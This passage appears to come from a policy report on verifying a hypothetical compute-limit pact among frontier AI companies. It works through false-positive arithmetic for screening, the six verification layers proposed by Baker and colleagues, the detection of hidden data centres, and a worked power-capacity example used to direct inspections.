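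Suppose the five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) form a pact, and the keeper screens each of them every quarter. That makes 20 checks a year. If the screen catches 80% of breaches, the base-rate arithmetic gives:

| Honest checks wrongly flagged | False flags a year | Flags that are right, one breach a year | Flags that are right, one breach in five years |
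|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 4 | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | About 1 | 46% | 14% |
| 1% | About 0.2 | 81% | 45% |

The keeper would need a false-positive rate of about 1%, but would struggle to find out whether it had one. If 20 honest checks in the first year produced no flag, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 honest checks without a flag, or 15 years at 20 checks a year. By then the technology would have changed, so the early checks would be poor evidence of the current rate.

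The keeper could wait to act until several signals flag the same member. Suppose it used four signals, each of which wrongly flags an honest member 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, two or more would flag an honest member at once about 5% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because one popular product can increase a company's chip orders, spending, power use and hiring in the same quarter.

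A rumoured breach could set off the race that the pact was meant to prevent, so the keeper should treat a flag only as a reason to question the company privately.

### What inspectors and chip records could add

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to check that a developer's declared computing was what the developer claimed, and that the developer did no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. A developer that wanted to cheat would do so wherever the checks were weakest. If inspectors caught 90% of breaches at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a company that could build a hidden site would face a 30% risk of being caught.

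Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- Security features in the chips could record what each chip did.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters could show how much computing a site did in total. Inspectors could repeat samples of the declared work on computers they trust, then check whether all the declared work adds up to that total.
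- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report.
- Interviews could reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts.
- National intelligence agencies could collect their own evidence.

The last three layers rely on people, and Baker and colleagues think they would need relatively little preparation. The researchers expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. They treat satellite images and other open sources as less robust supplements to the six layers.

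Their report is about agreements between states. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also study such agreements, think that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail, because monitored chips stay monitored however low the limit is. They warn that someone hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed. For a pact among companies, misuse of known sites may be the more pressing problem, because a developer that already rents hundreds of thousands of chips has little reason to build a secret data centre.

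Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, are better placed to detect that misuse. They could compare the company's schedule of computing jobs with its declarations and ask engineers about any job they did not recognise. But they would see only what the company's systems recorded. Checking power meters or counting chips would often require permission from the cloud provider that owns the building. The pact could require members to write that permission into their contracts with providers.

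Suppose the user of a site like New Carlisle declares 300 million H100-hours of work in a 30-day month. By the earlier calculation, the site could supply 514 million. The gap of 214 million is nearly enough to train another Grok 4. But if the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the capacity could be from 367 million to 720 million, and the gap from 67 million to 420 million. Idle chips could also account for much of the gap. The public estimate is too rough to justify accusing the company, but it gives the evaluator a reason to ask for that month's power readings and job records.

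Public data could also direct inspectors in other ways. Inspectors could visit an undeclared site that satellite images and permits link to a member. If a new model is unexpectedly strong, they could ask for its training records. If a supplier's chip sales exceed the deliveries its customers have declared, inspectors could ask the supplier where the rest went. In each case the keeper would use the screen as COMCO did in See-Gaster, to choose where to look for better evidence. Unlike COMCO, the keeper could search only the premises that members and their suppliers had agreed to open.
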